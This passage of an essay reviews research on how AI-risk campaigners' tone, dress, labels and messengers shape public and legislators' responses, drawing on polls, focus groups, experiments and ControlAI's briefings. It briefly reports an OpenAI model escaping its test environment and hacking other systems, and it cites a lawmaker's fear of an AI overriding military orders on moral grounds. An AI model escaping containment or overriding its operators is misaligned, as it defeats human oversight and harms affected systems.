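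The marketing theory is most plausible for chief executives, who can warn about a product and keep building it. Jacobin notes that the warnings haven't hurt business, and Anthropic's record stock-market listing, with a prospectus that mentioned the end of humanity, is consistent with that. But investors may have bought the shares despite the warning, and companies put alarming risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Frightening people could also drive customers away. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news about AI's environmental impact made people say they would use AI less.

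The theory fits Coxon less well, because he gave up his job. A weaker version could still apply, since someone who has spent years working on a technology may overestimate its power, even after leaving. That would be a bias rather than a conflict of interest. A listener who suspects this bias could look for people with the same expertise whose careers never depended on AI being important.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026, in which liberal and conservative American men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

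For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. This may be because events persuade people better than authorities do, but the script also changed in other ways. For example, the new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanises them. Engagious also doesn't report the number of participants. The groups are better evidence that the three famous executives failed to convince conservatives than that the incident alone convinced them.

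Participants in July supported all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners who want regulation may therefore not need a speaker who can make extinction believable.

Distrust of the executives hasn't stopped Americans from worrying. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were in both groups. Distrust can also help the warning. A listener who thinks Altman is dishonest has a reason to discount what he says about the danger, but also a reason to worry that he is the one building the technology. Distrust of Pravda didn't add to the worry in this way, because readers had no reason to think the newspaper was building the submarine.

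Some popular video creators have a more ordinary conflict of interest, because campaign groups pay them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Future of Life Institute states on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month on digital media about AI. A separate eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Hank Green defended his paid episode by saying he wants viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

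When a creator is paid a fee to cover AI risk, the choice of topic is weak evidence of danger, though the fee doesn't weaken the arguments in the video. Nobody seems to have measured whether viewers of AI risk videos notice the sponsorship or mind it. Bryson Gillette found that social media and science communicators were among Americans' main sources of information about AI, while university researchers were among the most trusted. A creator who interviews a researcher may be able to provide both a large audience and a trusted source, so the groups have an understandable reason to risk sponsoring these videos.

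### What people expect an activist to be like

Audiences often have a picture of activists before they meet one. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and colleagues asked people to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. The descriptions were mostly unflattering and portrayed them as eccentric and militant. Participants were also less keen to spend time with activists who fitted this picture than with those who used milder methods.

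Their last experiment tested whether the stereotype affects how people respond to the message. Participants all read the same article urging them to live more sustainably. Some were told that its writer was a typical environmentalist who held rallies outside laboratories, some that the writer organised social events to raise money, and the rest neither. Readers were less inclined to follow the article's advice when they were told the rally organiser had written it. This is a source effect in the strict sense, and the kind of result that Anton Leicht worries about.

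The finding is a limited guide to AI. The samples were small, and the article recommended changes in personal habits, which readers could resist by imagining what sort of person they would become. A freeze on AI would not require the public to become a different sort of person. The experiment is also better evidence about tactics than about looks, because the writer's rallies marked them as typical.

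The few experiments on clothes are old. In 1968, young volunteers for the anti-war presidential candidate Eugene McCarthy cut their hair and dressed neatly to avoid alarming voters, a practice known as "Clean for Gene". John Darley and Joel Cooper tested the idea in a 1972 paper and found that people were less willing to take leaflets from campaigners dressed as hippies, and assumed that a candidate with hippie supporters held more radical views. The second finding matters more for AI campaigners, because a listener who doesn't know what a group is asking for may guess from how its members look, and mistake a request for safety tests for a plan to abolish computers.

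But conventional clothes don't suit every audience. Peter Suedfeld and colleagues sent petitioners into a peace demonstration in 1971 and found that demonstrators were more willing to sign for someone dressed like a hippie than for someone dressed conventionally. People seem to respond well to a speaker who looks like one of them. Jeffrey Ladish's muscle tank and inline skates may have suited a crowd of content creators in Berkeley and might put off people at a town meeting in Ohio, but nobody has tested either. What counts as odd has also changed a great deal since 1972, so even the direction of these results may not hold for every outfit.

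### How a crowd presents itself

The crowd at a march also conveys an image as a whole. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, or WUNC. Neat clothes and the presence of clergy or mothers with children suggest worthiness. Matching badges and chants suggest unity, a full street shows numbers, and marching in bad weather or making a sacrifice shows commitment.

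Ruud Wouters tested whether these displays win over the public in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019). He added a fifth quality, diversity, which means that the protesters come from different parts of society. People saw news reports of demonstrations, none of them about AI, that varied in how far the protesters displayed these qualities, and responded more favourably to protesters who displayed them. Diversity probably helps because viewers are more likely to see someone like themselves in a mixed crowd and identify with the protesters.

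AI campaigns tend to be strong in some of these qualities and weak in others. Guido Reichstadter's 30-day fast showed great commitment, but from only one man. PauseAI's march in London in November was united behind a single demand and drew perhaps 1,000 people, a large crowd for this cause but a small one for London. Irreplaceable's walkout, which included nurses and climate activists, was far more diverse, but a wider range of people also brings more varied complaints. A viewer who sees one placard about water and another about superintelligence may conclude that the protesters agree only on disliking AI companies. Campaigners could reduce this problem by having nurses and programmers carry signs with the same message.

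### Labels and press images

Opponents' most common word for AI campaigners is "doomer", which industry-backed political groups apply to the whole AI safety community. It lumps together PauseAI marchers, researchers who brief legislators and people who expect the worst. It also makes pessimism sound like a character trait, so listeners need not ask how the person reached the conclusion.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a harsher charge in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He also compared the movement to the coalition behind Prohibition in America, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers profited from the ban. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a stake too. If he means that members believe in the danger because their friends do, their warnings are not independent, but that would explain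 Coxon's alarm only if Coxon had also got it from his friends.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. The claim about money is partly true, since the movement has very rich donors. Two of the most influential, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. The claim that this money created the public's unease is much weaker, because people can worry about their jobs or a nearby data centre without a philanthropist's prompting. The industry's political groups are also spending heavily. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing to both camps had polarised the field.

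Some coverage of the September protests combined the charge about money with mockery of how the protesters looked. On Friday 18 September 2026, a small group marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put the props in the headline, before mentioning what the marchers wanted. Eastman also put the word "protests" in quotation marks. The article appeared on Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, and one hostile headline doesn't show how the press in general treated the march.

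The displays of unity that Tilly describes can impress some viewers and make others suspicious. A sympathetic viewer may see matching T-shirts as a sign that people are serious enough to organise, while a viewer who has heard that billionaires fund the panic may wonder who paid for the shirts. Wearing suits would not have solved this for the campaigners, because identical suits would look just as organised. A crowd in its own clothes with handmade signs might be harder to call manufactured, but it would look less united. Robots on a march give photographers a reason to come, but the headline may then be about the robots.

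No study appears to have measured whether labels such as "doomer" change what people think of the risk. The September polls offer a rough check. Two weeks after the headlines about hysteria and sales pitches, most Americans were still concerned about human survival, so the labels had not persuaded most of the public that there was nothing to worry about. They may still have kept the number of concerned people from being higher, or put people off joining a group.

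### Do "nerdy white men" put other people off?

Some people who worry about AI risk think the movement's public face, which they describe as nerdy white men, drives away everyone else. The description is partly true. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born creator who took part in the Berkeley fellowship, said that San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room." About 70% of her audience are women, and many belong to the African diaspora. Seven of the dozen or so fellows were women, which suggests the organisers wanted to reach beyond the usual crowd.

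Women are more receptive to the message than men, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these messengers put women off it. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans in 2023 about a pause in AI research, women were more supportive than men. In the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was among the three most popular approaches for women but not for men. Men made up 66% of the 16% of adults who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as normal or as fast as possible. If half the people surveyed were women, about 21% of men and 11% of women held that view.

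These figures count against the claim that women reject the warning because of who delivers it. Who delivers it could still matter, though. Women may be more cautious about AI for other reasons, and might be even more supportive if they heard the warning from people they identified with. Many of those surveyed had probably never seen an AI campaigner, and if so, their answers don't show how they would react to one.

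The pattern for race is different. Black respondents made up 24% of those who wanted companies to press ahead with superhuman AI, a larger share than in the survey as a whole, while those opposed were more often white. This would fit with white campaigners failing to reach Black Americans, but age may explain some of it. Supporters were also younger, more likely to live in big cities and much more likely to work in technology, and Bryson Gillette did not report the effect of race after controlling for these differences.

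Backing a pause in a survey is also easier than going to a meeting where nobody looks like you. The movement's image could therefore strongly affect who joins even if it has little effect on opinion. Among Republican women, 31% trust nobody on AI safety. A campaign that wanted their help might do better with a speaker from their own church or school board than with another researcher. That is only a guess from the research on identification, though the neighbour in Sparkman and Attari's experiment aroused no more interest than the scientist did.

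## Does an alarming tone help or hurt?

Some campaigners think people won't act on AI risk until they are scared, while others think scared people stop listening. Both camps can cite message tests, but most of these tests compare themes, such as extinction, unemployment or harm to children. They provide little evidence about tone, meaning whether a message sounds fearful or hopeful, urgent or polite. If a test found that people respond better to "AI could take your job" than to "AI could kill everyone", it wouldn't show whether the second warning would work better if delivered more calmly.

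### Fear and hope

A master's student at the University of Oxford has come closest to testing the tone of extinction warnings. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe because people misused them or nobody could control them. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

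The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one. After reading the fearful article, 9% of people gave the risk of extinction the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which seems to have limited its effect.

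The student then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for this. The hopeful one increased it the most, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The more frightened readers were, the more they supported the agency, so if the hopeful article did have an advantage, feeling hopeful was probably not the reason. Its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which may explain any advantage, since people who think no agency could control AI have little reason to want one, even if they are terrified of it.

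However, the fearful article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less, possibly because readers who have just learned that capable people are working on the problem see less need to stop. The best tone may therefore depend on the demand, since sounding hopeful may weaken the case for a pause but not the case for a regulator.

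The articles differed in content as well as tone. The hopeful one described efforts to reduce the danger, which could persuade a person to support regulation without making them feel any more cheerful. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. The student tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and advised readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

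Another student experiment, for an honours thesis, varied how vividly a story presented the same danger. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics about many. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one person raised it slightly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

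Campaigners could write about an imaginary victim of an AI takeover, since there are no real ones yet to interview. The most compelling story in the experiment was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in the future rather than based on a news report.

### Telling people and asking them

The best evidence on urgency comes from climate campaigning. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial in which more than 350,000 Facebook users each saw a randomly chosen version of an advertisement for a local Extinction Rebellion talk in Birmingham, Cardiff or Oxford. The text either urged people to act, telling them not to stand by idly, or politely invited them. The picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

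LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that exhortations in advertisements drew more clicks than polite requests, especially alongside a picture of a flood, though people in earlier focus groups had said they would prefer a polite request. Campaigners often choose their wording by asking people what would persuade them, which in this case would have led them to pick the advertisement that drew fewer clicks.

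Ganga Shreedhar, who works at LSE, attributes the result to congruence, meaning a match between the tone of a message and the situation it describes. In LSE's interview *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar says that a gentle request during an emergency makes people doubt that there is one. Tadepalli made much the same complaint about the friendly protesters outside Anthropic.

Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, would suggest the reverse. Both ideas may be right, because the trial counted only clicks. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, notes that even the best combination of text and picture drew clicks from only about 2% of users in Birmingham and about 1.5% in the other cities. An order not to stand by idly could attract a few more people while irritating many of the other 98%, and the trial would record only the gain. That might be worthwhile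 for a group trying to fill a hall, but not for one trying to persuade a majority.

Clicking also takes little commitment. Glessmer suggests some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices, and the researchers could not measure how many went to a talk.

The result may not carry over to AI. If Shreedhar's explanation is correct, urgency works when the audience can already see an emergency. People in Cardiff responded least to the advertisements despite facing a higher flood risk than people in the other cities, and Shreedhar suggests that a risk motivates people only if they know about it and connect it with climate change. Most people have seen a flood, at least on the news, but AI campaigners have no similar photograph of a system escaping human control, so "Don't stand by idly" may sound odd to people who can't see what is happening.

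### Why extinction comes last

The best-known finding against "doom" messages is about theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

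The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling and subtract the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. If people picked a message as most compelling in 30% of its appearances and least compelling in 20%, it would score +10.

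MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message, because many people rate everything highly and MaxDiff makes them choose. But each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores are relative, and some theme has to come last even if all six are very persuasive. Suppose an extinction message would lead 30% of people to sign a petition and every other message would lead 31% to sign. If people could sense that difference, extinction would finish last, although a campaigner would lose very few signatures by using it.

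The averages can also hide a message that works very well on a few people. Suppose one message moves 5% of people to join a campaign but seems absurd to the rest, while another seems reasonable to everyone but moves nobody to join. The second would score far higher, but a movement whose largest marches attract about a thousand people might grow faster with the first. In the test, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

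MaxDiff doesn't measure belief or action either. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants could only predict this. Extinction Rebellion's focus groups made a similar prediction and were wrong. The ranking of jobs is also doubtful because people in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

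Extinction is still probably a weak theme for the average person. Social Change Lab's British trial used a different method, in which each participant read about only one kind of harm, and people were again least willing to act on extinction. The low ranking is therefore unlikely to be just a result of using MaxDiff, although both teams measured intentions and so could share the same error.

The wording may also have affected the results. The researchers kept the messages similar in length and varied the "tactic", such as describing a risk, telling a story or appealing to what other people think. They concluded that theme mattered more than tactic. But with only three messages on each theme, one badly worded message can pull down the average. The mental health average would have risen to zero without one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality.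 The three extinction messages tested did poorly, but better-written ones might have done somewhat better.

### Is death the problem, or distance?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages performed poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they dismiss a message that everyone will die. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. And they remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is difficult with a danger nobody has experienced. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to messages about AI.

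If the main problem is that people avoid thinking about death, campaigners should drop extinction altogether, but if it is that the danger seems remote, they could keep the claim and make it more concrete. The second explanation fits the results better, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve mass death and still did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and older people. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots also attracted enormous public interest.

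*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, counts against the idea that the public can't face the end of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list it among the films that successfully mobilised people. They argue that nuclear war was not remote for that audience, which had seen pictures of Hiroshima and included many people who remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it suggests that people can respond to an apocalyptic message if they can picture the apocalypse.

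Americans also take large-scale AI disasters seriously when a question describes one concretely. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking states from regulating AI. Of those surveyed, 70% said an AI company should face major fines if its system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said the same if the system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Respondents had to assume that the harm had happened, so their answers show that they take the idea of a rogue AI seriously enough to want rules about it, but not that they expect one.

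Softening the tone of an extinction warning leaves a campaign's demands unchanged, but switching to a more popular theme can change what the campaign achieves. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, so a campaign that replaces the extinction warning with one about chatbots and teenagers may win only that narrower law.

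### What extinction warnings do to beliefs

A message that people find uncompelling can still change their minds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone roughly constant, so that the experiments would test the effect of content.

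The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are modest, but participants had read only a few lines. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

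Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, as Lennard and other critics on the left have complained. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten, but thought those harms more likely. Neither result was significant after correction, and neither appeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they read.

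These experiments measured the concerns of individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction risk could still crowd out other problems there. Testing that would require a study of editors and legislators.

Participants also thought that existential risks, if they occurred, would have about as much impact as present harms such as misinformation. This is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity, so some of them may not have taken the scenario literally. In that case, explaining how it could happen would help them more than describing it in scarier terms.

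The Harvard event gave its audience more of that help. Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in a conversation that included counterarguments. Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out the book's title as the kind of message most people would dismiss. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.

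The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range from 40–60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the midpoints of those two ranges, 50% and 70%. The average estimate rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no control group, and some people in this self-selected audience may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

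Even a successful warning may not make AI more important to people. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a June poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. People who expected extinction were therefore barely more likely than everyone else to make AI a priority (roughly 7%, compared with 5% or 6%).

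"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters. Some may have thought that extinction was far off, or that no candidate could do anything about it. The student experiment at Oxford suggests the second belief matters, since readers supported regulation more when they thought it would work. But the poll is a serious problem for campaigners who assume that people who accept the risk will automatically demand action.

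### Making the danger believable

Engagious's focus groups came closest to showing what could make a catastrophe seem realistic. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious planned to start with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the trust this built to introduce catastrophic risks. That was not enough in July and worked only in August, when the script placed the OpenAI model's escape between the present problems and the future ones.

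The August script also mentioned science fiction, and participants named films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem like entertainment. Engagious thought the films gave people in the focus groups a familiar reference point. Both could be true, since a film can make a danger easier to imagine but harder to take seriously. After a real incident, films may no longer make the danger harder to take seriously.

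The August script was probably more frightening than the July one, but it also gave evidence. A factual account of an AI system breaking into another company's computers is alarming without dramatic language, and a campaigner who copied only the script's drama would leave out the evidence, which matters more. The incident happened in July 2026, nine months after Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages, so an extinction message that refers to it might do better today.

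Campaigners also worry about smaller choices of wording. A common criticism is that anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person, makes AI seem more powerful than it is. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about recommendation systems or the models underlying chatbots. Readers of one version were told that nobody fully understood how the models "think", and readers of the other that nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them.

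Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence on 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that anthropomorphic wording made no difference, and the evidence on the other was inconclusive. The outcomes included fear of losing control of AI and views of its impact on society.

Another 97 participants read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards they thought AI's impact on society was worse than they had before (Bayes factor of about 147,000), and they were less confident in safety testing (about 37). The second result is less secure than a Bayes factor of that size would normally indicate, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and the later ones may have invited more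 doubt. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed participants' views about humans losing control of AI, which is central to the extinction argument.

Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style. They may be right, but their comparison can't establish this, because the Doomsday packet differed from the others in both substance and style. One of its excerpts compared AI with nuclear weapons and warned that the clock was ticking. Describing a model as thinking also isn't especially alarming, so campaigners can learn from the experiment that they needn't worry about such verbs, but not whether they should sound afraid.

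### Which complaints about "doom" are about tone?

Critics use the word "doom" both for a message's frightening tone and for its claim that everyone could die. One way to tell these complaints apart is to ask whether a campaigner could answer them by rewording the message. If so, the complaint is about tone.

| Complaint about "doom" messages | Tone or content? | What a campaigner could change |
|---|---|---|
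| They are so frightening that people stop listening | Tone | Describe the same danger more calmly |
| They order people about | Tone | Invite people to act instead of telling them to |
| They leave people feeling that nothing can be done | Mostly content | Explain a remedy and why it could work |
| They sound like science fiction | Mostly content | Add evidence, such as a real incident |
| Ordinary people care more about jobs and children | Content | Lead with another harm, and perhaps another demand |
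| They distract from harms that are already happening | Content | Give those harms more space |

The evidence for the two complaints about tone is weak. The fearful article in the Oxford experiment raised concern the most, though it lost some credibility, and Extinction Rebellion's commands attracted more clicks than its invitations. Extinction does seem to be a poor theme for mobilising the average person, but a softer tone can't fix that.

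None of these experiments tested the complaint that campaigners sound too certain, because none varied the stated probability of catastrophe while keeping everything else the same. After Soares argued at Harvard that catastrophe was nearly certain, the median answer was still only 60–80%. This might tempt campaigners to overstate the danger so that listeners reach the right number after discounting it, but critics would then have a valid objection to the substance of the message.

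## How do policymakers react to campaigners' style?

Politicians have more reasons than other people to care how campaigners come across. They want to be re-elected, so they use protests to judge how many voters care about an issue and what those voters want. They often meet campaigners in person, which few voters do. Supporting a group in public can also hurt them politically, because an opponent or a newspaper may hold the group's behaviour against them. Politicians might therefore give way to 50,000 marchers they find ridiculous, but refuse to be photographed with a small, odd group they privately agree with.

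### An experiment on Belgian politicians

The best evidence on how politicians read a protest concerns asylum, not AI. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) reports an experiment with 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders. About two-thirds of those contacted took part. In spring 2015, researchers visited the participants in their offices and showed each of them two fictional television news reports, each about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

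The main demand stayed the same, while the researchers varied Tilly's four qualities:

- **Worthiness:** the protesters marched calmly, or some broke shop windows and the police arrested troublemakers.
- **Unity:** everyone wanted clearer asylum rules, or some were there to call for peace in Syria.
- **Numbers:** more than 5,000 people came, which was more than expected, or about 500, which was fewer.
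- **Commitment:** the protesters had marched ten days earlier and planned to march again, or they had no further plans.

After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how much the protest interested them, how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it, for instance by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each quality added to these ratings.

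| Quality | Salience of the issue | Agreement with the protesters | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Worthiness | No clear effect | 0.38 | No clear effect |
| Commitment | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A protest with all four qualities scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a protest with none. Politicians' existing views mattered far more. The researchers' model predicts a score of 8.6 from the kind of politician most sympathetic to asylum seekers and 2.4 from the least sympathetic. Campaigners might therefore gain more from choosing whom to approach than from improving their marches. But Belgian politicians had argued about asylum for years, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protests on newer issues, which would include AI, to have more influence.

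The result for unity should worry broad coalitions such as the one behind the walkout to freeze AI. Hardly any Belgian politician would have objected to peace in Syria, so the second demand probably did harm by blurring the message. The protesters' diversity, which the researchers also varied, made no significant difference to the politicians, although Wouters later argued that diversity helps protesters win over ordinary citizens. A diverse crowd may therefore impress the public more than it impresses legislators, unless it is also bigger.

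Every politician in the experiment saw a protest, so the experiment can't show whether a small march is better than none. This gap is important for AI campaigners, whose marches have mostly been closer to 500 people than 5,000. The unworthy protesters were also violent, so the experiment provides little evidence about how politicians react to people who sit quietly in a doorway. And the politicians reported only what they might do. Some evidence on actual behaviour comes from *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda Setting Effect*, in which Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues found that media coverage of protests in six Western European countries affected which issues members of parliament asked questions about.

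### Briefing British lawmakers

The fullest account of how politicians respond to AI risk messages comes from ControlAI, a group that was trying to persuade them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the group's work with the UK's parliaments, reports that it started there in late 2024 with no inside contacts. By February 2026, she writes, she had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign statement.

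García Martínez deliberately uses source effects. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she admits that she lacks the authority to make the case for extinction risk convincingly on her own. So she begins with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She also brings polls and press articles to show that constituents care, and lawmakers often ask to keep the articles.

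Her advice on appearance and manner is conventional. She tells advocates to wear a suit, accept a coffee even when time is short, and admit when a question is outside their expertise. She recalls a visitor whose meeting started late because parliamentary security had found a can of chickpeas in his bag, and she is sure the staff remember him for it. The advice is sensible, but it comes from experience, and no experiment has compared how lawmakers respond to the same advocate in a suit and in a T-shirt.

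García Martínez judges success by lawmakers' actions, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. She does not count politeness, because lawmakers rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the later figure at about one in two.

Signatures are better evidence than compliments, but they don't show how much the briefings achieved. The success rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the invitation. ControlAI also had no comparison group of similar lawmakers it did not brief. García Martínez acknowledges that other things were happening at the same time, such as a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and visibly rapid AI development.

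The statement's demands are also weaker than ControlAI's. It reports that eminent people have called extinction risk a global priority, says superintelligence would compromise national security, and calls for the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but it doesn't mention a ban. A lawmaker who thinks extinction is unlikely could still sign it.

More than 100 people signed ControlAI's statement, which contained the word "extinction". Staff and MPs who saw an early draft had told the group that nobody would sign anything containing that word. A milder statement might have attracted 200 signatories.

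The way support grew suggests that lawmakers do worry about who they are associated with. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, which García Martínez attributes partly to early supporters feeling they were taking a greater risk. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and each new signature took less effort. Rising alarm about AI could also have made signatures easier to get, but it would not explain the introductions.

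The nearest thing to an outside comparison is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which sets the campaign beside eight others in Britain. lgonza and a co-author wrote it, and they declare a conflict of interest because both belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found. In the 16 months to May 2026, ControlAI gained 125 signatories, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had gained about 45 a year, even though Parliament already accepted that climate change was a serious problem.

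That is an impressive pace for such an unfamiliar cause. But the campaigns asked for different commitments in different political conditions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of ControlAI's style from that of its timing. By lgonza's count, 48.5% of briefed lawmakers who had not already signed did so afterward. At that rate, about 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so 40 or more of the 125 probably came from people who signed without a briefing.

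### What officials already think

Many officials feel unqualified to judge AI, which gives them a reason to rely on the messenger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

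Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Campaigners may have contributed to the rise, since the second survey took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter and around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the surveys, and officials who had never heard of either document could have changed their minds after using it.

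These surveys are now old, and local officials don't write national law. More recent evidence from Congress is anecdotal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion in April 2026 at which each member aired fears about AI, though not all the same ones. One worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data. Another feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from using lethal force. A campaigner who hears that a legislator is "worried about AI" therefore still knows little about which rules that legislator would support.

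### When officials question the motive

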